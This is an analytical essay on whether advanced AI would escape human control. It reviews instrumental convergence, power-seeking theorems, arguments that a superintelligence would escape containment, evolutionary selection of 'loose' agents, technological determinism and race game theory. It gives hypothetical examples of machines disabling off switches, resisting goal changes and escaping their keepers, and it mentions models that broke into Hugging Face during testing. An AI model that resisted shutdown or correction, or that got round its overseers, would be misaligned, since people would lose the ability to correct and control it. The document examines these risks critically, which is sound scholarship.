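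Suppose, for example, that the machine's only goal is to win games, and that it expects to win 1,000 if nobody interferes. There is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off after 500 wins. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 500 = 900 wins. If it disables the switch, it loses the time it needs to win 10 games but can still expect 990 wins, so it disables the switch.

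The same numbers show how the conclusion could fail. If the designers gave the machine a second goal that penalized tampering with the switch by more than the value of 90 wins, it would leave the switch alone. Instrumental convergence is a tendency that appears when nothing in the goal opposes it. But designers would have to think of every such shortcut in advance, and a cleverer machine would find more of them.

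A machine would resist changes to the goal itself for a similar reason. Häggström gives the example of a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it considered whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it would need a standard for comparing the two, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. Switching to ecosystems would nearly always mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its old goal. Häggström's closest human comparison is a heroin addict who robs his elderly mother to pay for the next dose.

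### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, presented in 2021 by Alexander Turner and co-authors, gave part of this reasoning a mathematical form. It studied idealised agents that move between the states of a small artificial world and collect a reward that depends on the state. Turner and his colleagues defined power as, roughly, the ability to do well under a wide range of possible rewards. They proved that in worlds with certain symmetries, the best course of action under most reward functions is one that keeps more options open.

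In a simple example, an agent can either be switched off, which is one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these outcomes, and in 18 of them the highest reward goes to an outcome that requires staying on. An agent that seeks only the highest final reward would therefore avoid the off switch under 75% of the assignments. If staying on led to 99 outcomes instead of three, the figure would be 99%. This happens even if nobody designs the rewards to favor survival, because most of the possible outcomes require staying on.

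The theorem is also limited by this counting, which treats every way of shuffling the rewards as equally relevant, whereas developers choose rewards for a purpose. If they gave the highest reward to switching off on request, their agent would be among the 25% and would switch off. The theorem also assumes an agent that finds the best possible plan in a world with a finite number of states, all of which it can observe. A trained neural network does not do that. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the result to many decision procedures that fall short of the best plan, but applying a result about most possible goals to the goals that training produces still requires separate evidence.

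These papers also use "power" in a limited, mathematical sense. An agent that moves from a dead end to a crossroads gains power, even though nobody loses any. Concluding that an AI would take power from people requires also assuming that people limit its options, as they do when they can switch it off.

### Tools, rabbits and jailers

Vinge compares the relationship between an ultraintelligent machine and humans to that between humans and rabbits, and says the machine would no more be our tool than we are theirs. But a machine can exceed its owner's ability and still be a tool, as a pocket calculator does at arithmetic. Humans are not the tools of rabbits because humans have purposes that rabbits did not choose and cannot change. Unlike rabbits, which had no part in designing humans, people will design the first superhuman machines, or at least the process that produces them.

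Vinge considered designing rules into the machine's mind. He thought that any rules strict enough to work would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition would then favour the more dangerous version. This supports the premise that developers cannot make a superintelligence accept correction, but the argument depends on competition between developers. If every company had to follow the same rules, his objection would be much weaker.

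Vinge argues that a superintelligence would escape its keepers. He asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. For each hour of the jailers' time, the prisoner would have about 114 years to plan an escape. Chalmers adds that a perfectly sealed AI would be useless because people could learn nothing from it. A superintelligence that could communicate might describe the diseases it would cure and the lives it would save if somebody let it out. He concludes that if it wanted to escape, it almost certainly would. Both arguments are informal, and neither proves that containment must fail.

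The economist Robin Hanson proposed that people and AI systems manage their conflicts through contracts and law, as older and younger generations do. He thought it more important for AI systems to obey the law than to share human values. Chalmers doubted that people would have enough to offer in such a contract, or that a much more powerful AI would have much incentive to respect the legal system. He wrote that the AI's own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants.

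### Yudkowsky and Soares

The best-known current statement of the view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone will die. They want governments to agree to stop the work before that happens.

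Yudkowsky and Soares devote much of the book to the premise that developers cannot choose a superintelligence's goals. They describe modern AI as grown rather than crafted, because developers cannot tell from a model's numbers what the system is aiming at. A system that behaves well in training may be pursuing something that only coincided with good behaviour there. They compare this to evolution, which rewarded people for finding energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy artificial sweeteners, which contain almost no energy. They argue that a superintelligence would also end up with strange preferences, and that most of the things it might prefer would not involve keeping humans alive.

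One obvious weakness in the comparison with evolution is that developers test their models and retrain them if they dislike the results, while evolution had no such check. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that these tests take place while people are still stronger than the AI, and that the test that matters comes when the AI is strong enough to win, when nobody can try again after a failure. Their answer is persuasive if AI becomes that strong suddenly, but if many systems of gradually increasing strength come first, developers would see more of the failures while they could still correct them.

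### An opponent that can be bargained with

In this view, a superintelligence would resemble a force of nature only in its effect on people, who would be unable to stop it and might die without anyone having wished them harm. The danger comes from its aims. Unlike a flood, the chess machine has a goal and understands what its off switch does, so it disables the switch.

In an example from Häggström, a still more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip machine. It threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip it finds, but promises to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden, if the machine adopts the new goal. The machine compares the numbers and agrees. Unlike a tsunami, something with aims can be swayed by threats and offers, provided that the other side is strong enough to make them credible. People who hold this view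 are therefore pessimistic because they expect humans to be too weak to do so, not because they think a superintelligence would be unresponsive to reasons.

### Objections to the explosion argument

After hearing Chalmers present his argument in New York, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Pigliucci also thought Chalmers had shifted the burden of proof by asking why better machines should be impossible instead of giving reasons to expect them. It seemed to him that the defeaters reduced the argument to saying that a claim is true unless something proves it false.

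The published paper answers part of this by defining the three levels, giving reasons for each premise and restricting what counts as a defeater. The comparison with a mouse is still not a measurement, but Chalmers offers a version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence". It requires an ability that can be used to increase itself, as programming ability might if better programmers could create better programmers. Increasing that ability must also increase others, such as the ability to do science or wage war. Chalmers calls the strength of that connection an open question. This matters here because an explosion in programming ability would threaten human control only if it brought enough skill at strategy, persuasion or acting in the physical world.

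Pigliucci also suggested unplugging the machines. That works against any system that has no reason to prevent it or lacks the means, and OpenAI was able to shut down the models that broke into Hugging Face. The argument from instrumental convergence is that a sufficiently capable system would anticipate being shut down and try to prevent it.

Prinz (2012), in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, objected that Chalmers's argument proves "both too much and too little". Prinz argued that if the reasoning were right, the singularity would already exist. Chalmers's reply explains that the objection draws on Bostrom's idea that superintelligent beings could run vast numbers of simulated worlds. Most beings like us would then live in simulations, so we probably do too, and our creators would be likely to destroy us before we built an AI++ that threatened them. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, which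 opens the symposium on Chalmers's paper, summarises Prinz's position as holding that either we are simulated and the singularity is here, or we are not and it will never come, and that in both cases we are doomed but have nothing to worry about.

Chalmers replied that superintelligent beings would probably run millions of simulations at once and look only at the statistics afterwards. Simulated worlds that nobody watches would pose little danger to their creators, who would have little reason to destroy them. Prinz had also suggested that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might wipe out humanity first. Chalmers accepted that this could prevent superintelligence, but his conclusion already allows for such "defeaters". This second objection makes superintelligence less likely but does not show that any of his premises is false.

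The AI researcher Drew McDermott argued that a series of ever smaller improvements may approach a limit, as with the halving gains. Chalmers answered that he had defined each step in his argument as an improvement of at least a fixed size. This is correct, but it leaves open whether such steps will keep coming. Chalmers called the proportionality thesis the key issue and was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on it, although, according to Awret's introduction, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander worried about diminishing returns. David Thorstad and Toby Walsh have since raised objections of this kind.

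Chalmers passed on a parody of the argument from a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher is one who surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects one, presumably because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because the human brain limits what any pupil can learn. A defender of Good's argument has to show that designing AI is different. AI is different in that it has no fixed brain size, but this does not establish the proportionality thesis.

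### Whether one kind of intelligence can do both jobs

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise a different problem. They accept that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and they also accept the orthogonality thesis. But they argue that these two claims use "intelligence" in different senses, so together they don't show that AI threatens human survival.

The claim about superintelligence concerns *general intelligence*, the full range of human mental abilities extended further, while the orthogonality thesis concerns *instrumental intelligence*, skill at finding the means to a given end. Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and a general, who has to keep deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

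If both claims concern general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful. Humans can examine their goals and sometimes change them for moral reasons, so a mind that exceeds humans in every field should be able to do this too. If both claims concern instrumental intelligence, the thesis can still hold, but the danger disappears, because a program that can reason only about chess cannot threaten anyone. It becomes dangerous when it can reason about things outside the game, such as electricity supplies and off switches. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can do this should be unable to question the goal of winning.

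Müller and Cannon give the example of an imaginary superintelligent program that plays the board game Go. People who believe in the danger assume that the program could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but they seem to assume that it could not think that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

Häggström replies that the program could consider both thoughts and would accept only the first. He points out that more intelligence makes some ideas harder to accept, such as the idea that the moon is made of green cheese. A machine whose only goal is to win at Go judges importance by games won, so it would consider nothing more important than winning. It could master human ethics and still not care about them. Similarly, a historian can explain exactly why the moral code of another age required a duel over an insult without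 wanting to fight one.

This is a good answer to the charge that the argument changes the meaning of a word. A machine that is very good at finding ways to achieve goals would need an accurate picture of the world, including human morality, and it could use that picture to pursue any goal. But Häggström admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a final goal that reflection would not change.

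He also says that morality would restrain the machine only if an objective morality existed, any sufficiently intelligent mind could discover it, and anyone who discovered it would act on it. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. Häggström calls the combination a "tall order" but gives it some probability, which lowers his estimate of the risk. He estimated the danger to human survival over the next hundred years at around 10%.

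Even if all three conditions held, people might not be safe. Häggström cites Bostrom's example of a world in which the true morality requires maximizing pleasure. A superintelligence that followed it would turn all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. Müller and Cannon also think a superintelligent being might judge human extinction to be the best outcome, although they say "risk" would then be the wrong word for it.

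Müller and Cannon still expect that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly, even without superintelligence or a singularity. Chalmers raises a doubt that affects both sides: it is not obvious that every AI will keep its goals separate from its reasoning, or that humans do. If future systems have goals that shift with training and circumstances, the single-minded paperclip machine is a poor model of them, but people would also find it hard to control machines whose goals kept changing.

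## The view that AI development is a natural process

Some writers think the force beyond human control is technological development as a whole. On this view, the goals of any particular AI system matter less, because progress would continue even if every machine were obedient. People make all the decisions, but competition, physics or the logic of invention leaves them little choice.

People who hold this view disagree about whether the process is good. Kurzweil and the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating jobs, welcome it and expect it to make people healthier and richer. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety sees a similar lack of control as a threat, as did the French thinker Jacques Ellul. The proposed mechanisms also differ, and some are much more convincing than others.

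### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil traced exponential change back to the beginning of evolution on Earth. He attributed it to positive feedback, in which each stage of evolution produces more capable methods that help create the next stage faster. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, he describes how evolution created humans, who created technology and then used it to create better technology. In this view, AI is the next step in a process that began with the first living things.

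Kurzweil's main evidence is the history of computing. He told Science Friday that progress had followed a straight line on a logarithmic graph for 81 years, even as engineers moved from relays to transistors and then to integrated circuits. He accepts that each type of hardware starts slowly, improves quickly and then levels off. But he argues that the pressure to find a replacement grows as it levels off, and that the series of S-shaped curves adds up to one smooth rise.

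In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 an AI would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their written answers. He also predicted that by 2045, $1,000 would buy a billion times more computing power than all the human brains of 2005 combined. In the Science Friday interview, he kept the 2045 date and said that the 2029 milestone would probably come early. He does not expect the machines to be alien, because he thinks they will develop within human society and reflect its values.

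The obvious objection is that Kurzweil's law summarises a past trend, whereas a law of nature such as gravity also holds in the future. His confidence that a new kind of hardware will arrive when the old one fails rests on about five kinds of computer. Critics of the book point to space travel, where anyone who extrapolated from the 1969 moon landing would have wrongly expected large lunar bases. Chip companies also helped to produce the trend in computing. For decades they used Moore's law as a shared target and planned their research to meet it, so the trend depended partly on their willingness to keep funding it.

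### Accelerationism

In the 1990s, the British philosopher Nick Land offered a darker version of this view, treating capitalism and machine intelligence as parts of a single process that drives itself. In his account, markets reward whatever makes production more efficient, the profits pay for more capable machines, and the cycle repeats without any human purpose. Land did not expect humans to remain in charge, and he did not regret this.

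Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, is more cheerful and bases its explanation on physics. Its founders, who include the physicist Guillaume Verdon, drew on Jeremy England's theory that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to arrange itself in ways that absorb and dissipate that energy. They see life, markets and AI as successively better ways of doing this, and efforts to slow AI as working against the tendency of the universe.

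Thermodynamics cannot support that conclusion. It rules out some processes, such as perpetual motion, but it allows a planet with data centres, a planet with only forests and a planet of bare rock, which also turns sunlight into heat. So no one can use it to predict whether people will build superintelligence. Even if someone could, people would need a further reason to think that they should help build it.

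### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, relies on a mechanism that biologists already understand. Natural selection does not require DNA. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for it, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all of them:

- **Variation.** Individuals differ. Companies and armies will want agents with different skills and goals.
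- **Retention.** Each version resembles the one before. Developers copy and modify earlier systems, and even when they train a new one from scratch they reuse data and designs.
- **Differential fitness.** Some variants spread faster than others. Customers buy more of the agents that work well, and competitors imitate them.

Web browsers have evolved in this sense, though they don't reproduce or want anything. Chrome added features that users liked, while Internet Explorer became slow and incompatible with many websites. Chrome's design spread further when Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in favor of Edge, which now uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

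Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish AI systems. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon die out.

He illustrates the danger with a story he calls hypothetical and speculative. Companies give their agents goals together with limits such as "don't break the law", and less responsible companies weaken this to "don't get caught breaking the law". Agents with weaker limits have more options, so they do slightly better. After months without a mistake, managers remove the human checks to save money. Eventually the agents control bank accounts, hire and fire staff, and help design the next generation. Many generations of agents could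 pass in the time it takes to raise one child, so selection would have many chances to act.

Selection can turn a small advantage into dominance. Suppose 90 of 100 companies use the strict agent, 10 use the loose one, and use of the loose agent grows 10% faster in each round of purchases. The loose agent overtakes the strict one after 24 rounds and has about 93% of the market after 50, even if nobody wanted that result.

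But the outcome depends on the conditions under which the agents compete, and people set many of them. If fines and lost customers made the loose agent grow 10% slower than the strict one, its share would fall below 1% after 24 rounds. Breeders who turned wolves into dogs also relied on variation, retention and differential fitness, and they selected for tameness. Hendrycks answers that companies under pressure will select for profit, and that an agent that only appears useful can spread as well as a useful one. He accepts that unprecedented coordination could prevent the competition, and he proposes limits on what agents may do and institutions that reward cooperation.

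His definition of selfishness is also very wide. An AI that takes over a task and puts somebody out of work often counts as selfish, and by that standard so would a mechanical loom. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people develop more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. Behaviour of this kind will plausibly spread, but the claim that deception and power-seeking will spread too is stronger and needs evidence about which agents companies keep.

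### Technology that people adapt to

Older writers reached a similar conclusion without drawing on biology. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Google DeepMind who wrote his thesis on the subject, summarised their views in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Lewis Mumford wrote of "the Machine", which people serve as cogs. Ellul wrote of "la technique", roughly the most functional way of doing anything. He held that people do choose, but under pressure from what the situation demands, and that la technique is always the answer. Langdon Winner described technology as autonomous and worried about a "sea of unintended consequences", in which neither a plan nor a fixed structure sets the direction.

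American suburbs are a good example of this. Once a city has spread out to suit the car, a resident may dislike driving but still need a car to reach work and the shops. The car has no aims, but it leaves people with fewer practical choices than they had before. Dafoe calls this kind of inertia technological momentum.

Later scholars, called social constructivists, objected that "technology" in this sense is a vague abstraction. When they studied how particular inventions developed, they found people with interests and competing ideas, and many dead ends. Nobody knew at the start what a bicycle would eventually look like. They also distrusted the politics of determinism, because a company that says it has no choice is avoiding responsibility for what it does.

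Dafoe thinks both groups are partly right because they studied different things. Researchers who look closely at individual decisions tend to conclude that decisions matter, while those who study long periods tend to find patterns that no decision explains. He compares the constructivists to scientists who know that wind and falling rocks make waves. They so dismiss a colleague who has correctly noticed that the sea rises and falls with the position of the moon but can't explain why.

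The spread of farming shows that a process made entirely of human choices can be beyond any one person's power to change. According to Dafoe, the evidence suggests that the typical person's health and welfare fell after the agricultural revolution and stayed lower until the Industrial Revolution. Farming spread anyway, probably because it feeds more people from the same land, so farmers came to outnumber their neighbours. A family that went back to hunting would have changed its own life but not the trend. The fact that people make every decision about AI therefore does not refute the claim that its development is beyond their control, though it does mean that enough people acting together could change it.

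### Inventions in an order that nobody chose

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, go further than Dafoe. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can only delay. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides, because each invention depends on earlier ones. For example, nobody could invent the telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses.

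Much of their evidence is simultaneous discovery. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern method of smelting aluminium in 1886. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 became available around 2020, only two years before OpenAI trained it. They also point out that the Aztecs, who had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years, had irrigation, currency, street grids and professional armies when Cortés arrived in 1519.

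Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had never lived, people would still have had the telephone, and if OpenAI closed, another company would probably build similar models. But Bell and Gray both wanted to sell a telephone and lived under laws that let them, so the case does not show what happens when a society refuses an invention. The comparison with the Aztecs is also selective, since they had no ironworking or wheeled vehicles. Barnett and colleagues could reply that the Aztecs had no draught animals either. That is fair, but it means the path of technology depends more on local conditions than the image of the stream suggests. *Human Agency at Stake* reports a critic's argument that technological paths diverge.

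Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that countries have restricted nuclear power and stopped human cloning. They explain that nuclear power has substitutes and that cloning would take decades to bring any advantage. They limit their claim to technologies that offer a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, and they expect AI to be one because machines could in principle do any task. A thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms at once, while a vacuum cleaner still needs a person in the room. The distinction is reasonable, but it risks becoming circular. If people stopped a promising technology, a defender could always say that its advantage had not been large enough. To test the claim, somebody would have to judge the advantage before knowing whether people would stop the technology.

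They also want to speed up full automation, because they expect it to bring cures that would extend billions of lives. If the date matters that much, the power to delay automation matters too, and people who expect harm from it have a reason to use that power. The essay ends with a job ad for software engineers, so its authors have a commercial interest in the conclusion, although that doesn't make it false.

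An essay on the Cosmos Institute's blog calls the view that AI development is a natural process "more akin to faith than law". It argues that people have steered technology before and could do so again by building an AI equivalent of renewable energy, a better alternative that makes the harmful one less attractive. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit grants that humanity is not very coordinated now, but objects that its capacity to act deliberately has been growing. A civilisation with enough of that capacity could choose which possible inventions to pursue, so the past may be a poor guide to what people can refuse.

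### The competition argument

All of these accounts must explain why people who dislike a technology cannot simply decline it. Vinge's explanation is competition. He wrote that progress towards the singularity would continue even if every government understood and feared the danger. He argued that each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

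Dafoe makes the same point about technology in general. He argues that military and economic competition forces groups to adopt useful technologies. If one group adopts a useful technology, its neighbours must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to that group. This is his reply to opponents of determinism, who say that technology only opens a door and doesn't force anyone to go through.

A simple game shows when this argument works. Two countries, A and B, each choose whether to race towards a powerful AI or hold back. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for A. The game is symmetrical, so the same numbers apply to B with the roles swapped.

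| Outcome | Safe technology | Dangerous technology |
|---|---|---|
| A races, B holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | −1.4 |
| A holds back, B races | 0 | −2 |

With the safe technology, A does better by racing, whatever B does. Racing gives A 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred to hold back and get 3 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it matches Vinge's argument.

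A country has reason to race whatever its rival does if winning alone is better for it than joint restraint, and racing against a rival that is also racing is better than being left behind. Both conditions are necessary.

The "dangerous" column adds the risk of a disaster that would take 20 points from each country, including one that held back. The risk is 10% if one country races and 12% if both do. A lone racer therefore loses 2 points on average, which reduces its payoff from 4 to 2. Joint restraint gives each country 3, so A no longer wants to race if it expects B to hold back. But if B races, A still prefers to race, because holding back would mean losing the contest and would only reduce the risk of disaster from 12% to 10%. A's average payoff would be −1.4 if it raced and −2 if it held back.

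In the dangerous case, there are two stable outcomes, and A's choice depends on how far it trusts B. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks the chance of B racing is below 62.5%, and race if it thinks the chance is higher. Countries that fear the technology may therefore race or hold back, whereas Vinge assumed they would race. Trust is harder with more players. If a country has ten rivals and each is independently 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all ten do is only about 35%.

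A would do better to hold back, whatever B did, if a second racer raised the risk by more than 5 percentage points, for example from 10% to 20%. A country has little reason to stop if it thinks its rival's project would be almost as dangerous without competition as with it. This may explain how a company can believe that AI endangers everyone and still build it.

An outside authority could also change the result by penalizing racing. In the safe case, a penalty of more than 1 point would make holding back the better choice for both sides. Governments often impose such penalties on companies, so competition between two firms in the same country is much less like a force of nature than competition between two great powers with no authority above them. Vinge's argument also assumes that a rival is close behind. A leader that is five years ahead could pause for a year and still be well ahead.

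Dafoe looked for a historical case in which people resisted competitive pressure and later had to face it, and he found one in Japan. Its rulers brought gun makers together in the 17th century and, by his account, paid them not to make guns. He says the country lost the technology, although historians have questioned how complete the loss was. Japan kept largely to itself for about two centuries. In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon, demanded that Japan open to trade, and said he would return with a larger force. Within about 15 years a new government had taken power, and it set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

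Japan had a real choice for two hundred years, which suggests that the process is not irresistible. The interviewer Rob Wiblin pointed out that being an island helped. But the choice lasted only until a stronger power decided to end it. AI developers have much less time, and they lack Japan's isolation because anyone with an internet connection can use a rival's model.

Open conflict is rare, and Dafoe agrees that military competition has declined in the modern era, but he argues that it still has an effect because people anticipate it. Leaders imagine losing to a rival and adapt before it happens, much as an aircraft designer tests a wing in a wind tunnel rather than waiting for a plane to crash. But leaders may be wrong about their rivals. In the late 1950s, American politicians feared a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles.

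### What "inevitable" can mean

People in this debate use the word "inevitable" to make several claims. An event is physically inevitable if the laws of nature will bring it about whatever people do, like the next solar eclipse. Nothing about AI is inevitable in this sense, because somebody has to build the chips and pay for the electricity. The physical facts that Barnett and colleagues cite limit the order in which people can invent things, but they don't make anyone invent them.

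A technology is economically hard to avoid if refusing it is possible but very expensive. Competition makes AI hard to refuse in this way, and the expense depends on a country's lead and on what its rivals do. A technology is politically hard to avoid if people would be better off refusing it together but cannot organise to do so. In the dangerous version of the race, both countries want to hold back but have no reason to trust each other. Better inspection might help with a political obstacle of this kind, though it could not prevent a natural event such as an eclipse.

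Beliefs about inevitability can also affect the outcome. Dotson (2015), a scholar of science and technology, studied how people come to think of certain technologies as obligatory or unavoidable, and noted that critics have long regarded technological determinism as antidemocratic. In the dangerous race, a country convinced that its rival will never stop has a reason to race, even if the rival was willing to hold back. People who announce that an AI race is unstoppable may therefore help to make it so, whereas predicting an eclipse has no effect on when it happens.

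Dafoe accepts that talk of inevitability can discourage people from imagining alternatives, but he thinks giving them a naive idea of what they can change is also harmful, because they may waste effort where competition will fully counteract it. He is more hopeful about changing the order in which technologies arrive. Engineers could have invented the seatbelt before the car, for example, and he sees AI safety research as a similar attempt to have the protection ready in time. Even this is difficult, because someone has to find two workable paths, predict where each will lead, and persuade people with money to take the better one.

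## The view that AI remains a human artefact

People design the chips that an AI model runs on, pay for its training and decide whether to sell the model. Customers decide what to connect it to. Unlike a storm, AI depends on human choices, and any of these people could choose differently.

Hardly anyone denies these facts about present-day systems. People disagree about whether human decisions will still determine what happens once the systems are far more capable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the fullest argument that human decisions will remain decisive, in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) and several later pieces.

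### Why a better model changes little at first

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, compare AI to electricity. They expect it to have profound effects, but through the same long process as earlier general-purpose technologies. The word "normal" in their essay's title misleads some readers, and they explain that it does not mean mundane or predictable.

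*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, describes four stages on this route. Researchers improve the models, which is happening fast. Companies then turn the models into products, such as coding agents. People have to learn to use those products well, and programmers found that accepting whatever an agent wrote was a poor way to produce serious software. Finally, organisations, professions and laws have to adapt to the technology. Narayanan expects this adaptation to take decades and thinks it has not really started, even in software.

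His historical example is the electric factory. In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine drove all the machines through gears and belts. Owners who replaced it with electric power and changed nothing else were disappointed. The gains took about 40 years to arrive, and came when owners realised they could send electricity wherever they needed it and rebuilt the factory around the assembly line, with new training, new ways of hiring and new labour laws.

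A large improvement in one task can have a small effect on the whole job. Narayanan puts coding and debugging at perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. If AI made the coding and debugging ten times faster and nothing else, a 30-hour project would still take 21 hours.

Unreliable agents slow adoption further. If an agent that succeeds at 70% of tasks gets the same 70% right every time, a company can safely hand those over. But if it fails unpredictably three times in ten at any task, somebody has to check all its work. Narayanan found that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these cases. When the team measured reliability separately, in models that three leading companies had released over about two years, it had risen by only five or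 ten percentage points, while accuracy had risen sharply. This is better evidence than the comparison with factories because it concerns AI itself, but developers are trying to make agents more reliable and may succeed.

These delays count against comparing AI to a force of nature, because people make decisions throughout the process. Unlike a town facing a tsunami, a hospital can try a diagnostic model in one department, for one purpose, and then remove it.

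Slow adoption offers much less protection against misuse, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI was normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, and agreed with them about jobs but not about danger. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker can use AI to break into a company without having to reorganise one first. The harm then depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared.

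Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. The break-in at Hugging Face does not fit this claim well, because OpenAI was still testing the models. The two could reply that connecting an agent to tools is a form of deployment, whatever the company calls it, and that somebody at OpenAI chose to do it. That is fair, but it means some deployment happens inside laboratories, before hospitals, courts or regulators have any say.

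### Intelligence without power

In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. A machine could have a lot of one and little of the other. For example, a program that forecast rain perfectly could not make it rain.

They expect the two to stay apart because many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so a better design cannot remove them. A superintelligence might propose a cancer drug in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to run clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. Other limits lie in the problem itself. Weather is chaotic, so even a superintelligence could not forecast it precisely a year ahead, and Narayanan thinks a surprising number of tasks are like this.

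He also argues that people owe most of their abilities to learning and tools. A visitor from the ancient world would find us superintelligent, although our brains are no better than theirs. If that is right, better AI makes people more capable too, and the fair comparison is between AI working alone and a person working with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that computers are far ahead in chess, so the argument depends heavily on how many other tasks are like chess.

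Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that safety does not require alignment, which means giving an AI system goals that fit human interests. People can instead restrict what a system can do, whatever its goals are. They wrote that such control "doesn't even seem particularly hard". This is their boldest claim, and anyone who accepts Vinge's argument about the slow-thinking jailers will reject it.

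If an AI's permissions matter more than its goals, the institutions that grant those permissions matter most. People who worry about alignment often imagine AI systems that own and run companies. Narayanan responds that a society in which AI hires and fires people has already gone badly wrong, even if the AI is aligned, and that people should refuse this future instead of treating it as inevitable. He thinks refusing it will take policy, politics and hard work. In an interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), he predicted that AI will do any task that can be specified precisely, but that people would be very unlikely to hand over the rest because of "unknown unknowns".

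According to the 2025 guide, many limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external to the system. The words in brackets make this advice as well as a prediction, and people may not follow the advice. A government could shorten clinical trials, and a firm could let an agent spend money without human approval. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this when they call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". They make a good case that people can keep control by limiting what they hand over to AI, but a weaker case that people will choose to do so.

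### Lanier and Floridi

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who works on chatbots himself, denies that AI exists. In *Oy, A.I.*, Lanier (2023) calls it a mystification that hides "a new kind of social collaboration". In his account, people wrote the text and a program recombines it using enormous statistical tables, so a chatbot has more in common with Wikipedia, which strangers also wrote together, than with a visitor from another planet.

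Lanier's description is a useful correction for models that learn from human writing, but it fits other systems less well. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to beat every human player using only the rules of the game and practice against itself. The description also leaves open who is in control, because people can together create something that none of them can stop, such as a stampede. Lanier does not claim that AI is safe, and he told UnHerd that people could use it to destroy themselves.

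The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2022) attacks belief in the singularity more directly in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*. He attributes three dogmas to "Singularitarians": that superintelligence is likely or at least possible, that it might well dominate humanity, and that the present generation must prevent it or make it benign. He is equally critical of "AItheists", who say that computers are only computers and so there is nothing to discuss.

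Floridi's main objection is to the claim that superintelligence "could" arrive. He accepts that the idea involves no contradiction, but he sees nothing in computer science that would lead to it, so he thinks the possibility gives nobody a reason to act. He compares it to the possibility that someone is a butterfly dreaming that it is a person, and contrasts it with the possibility that someone who already feels unwell will be sick tomorrow, which there is some reason to expect. He also mocks arguments from growth curves with a joke from *The Economist*, which calculated that turkeys would be as big as people within 150 years because their average weight had more than doubled since 1929.

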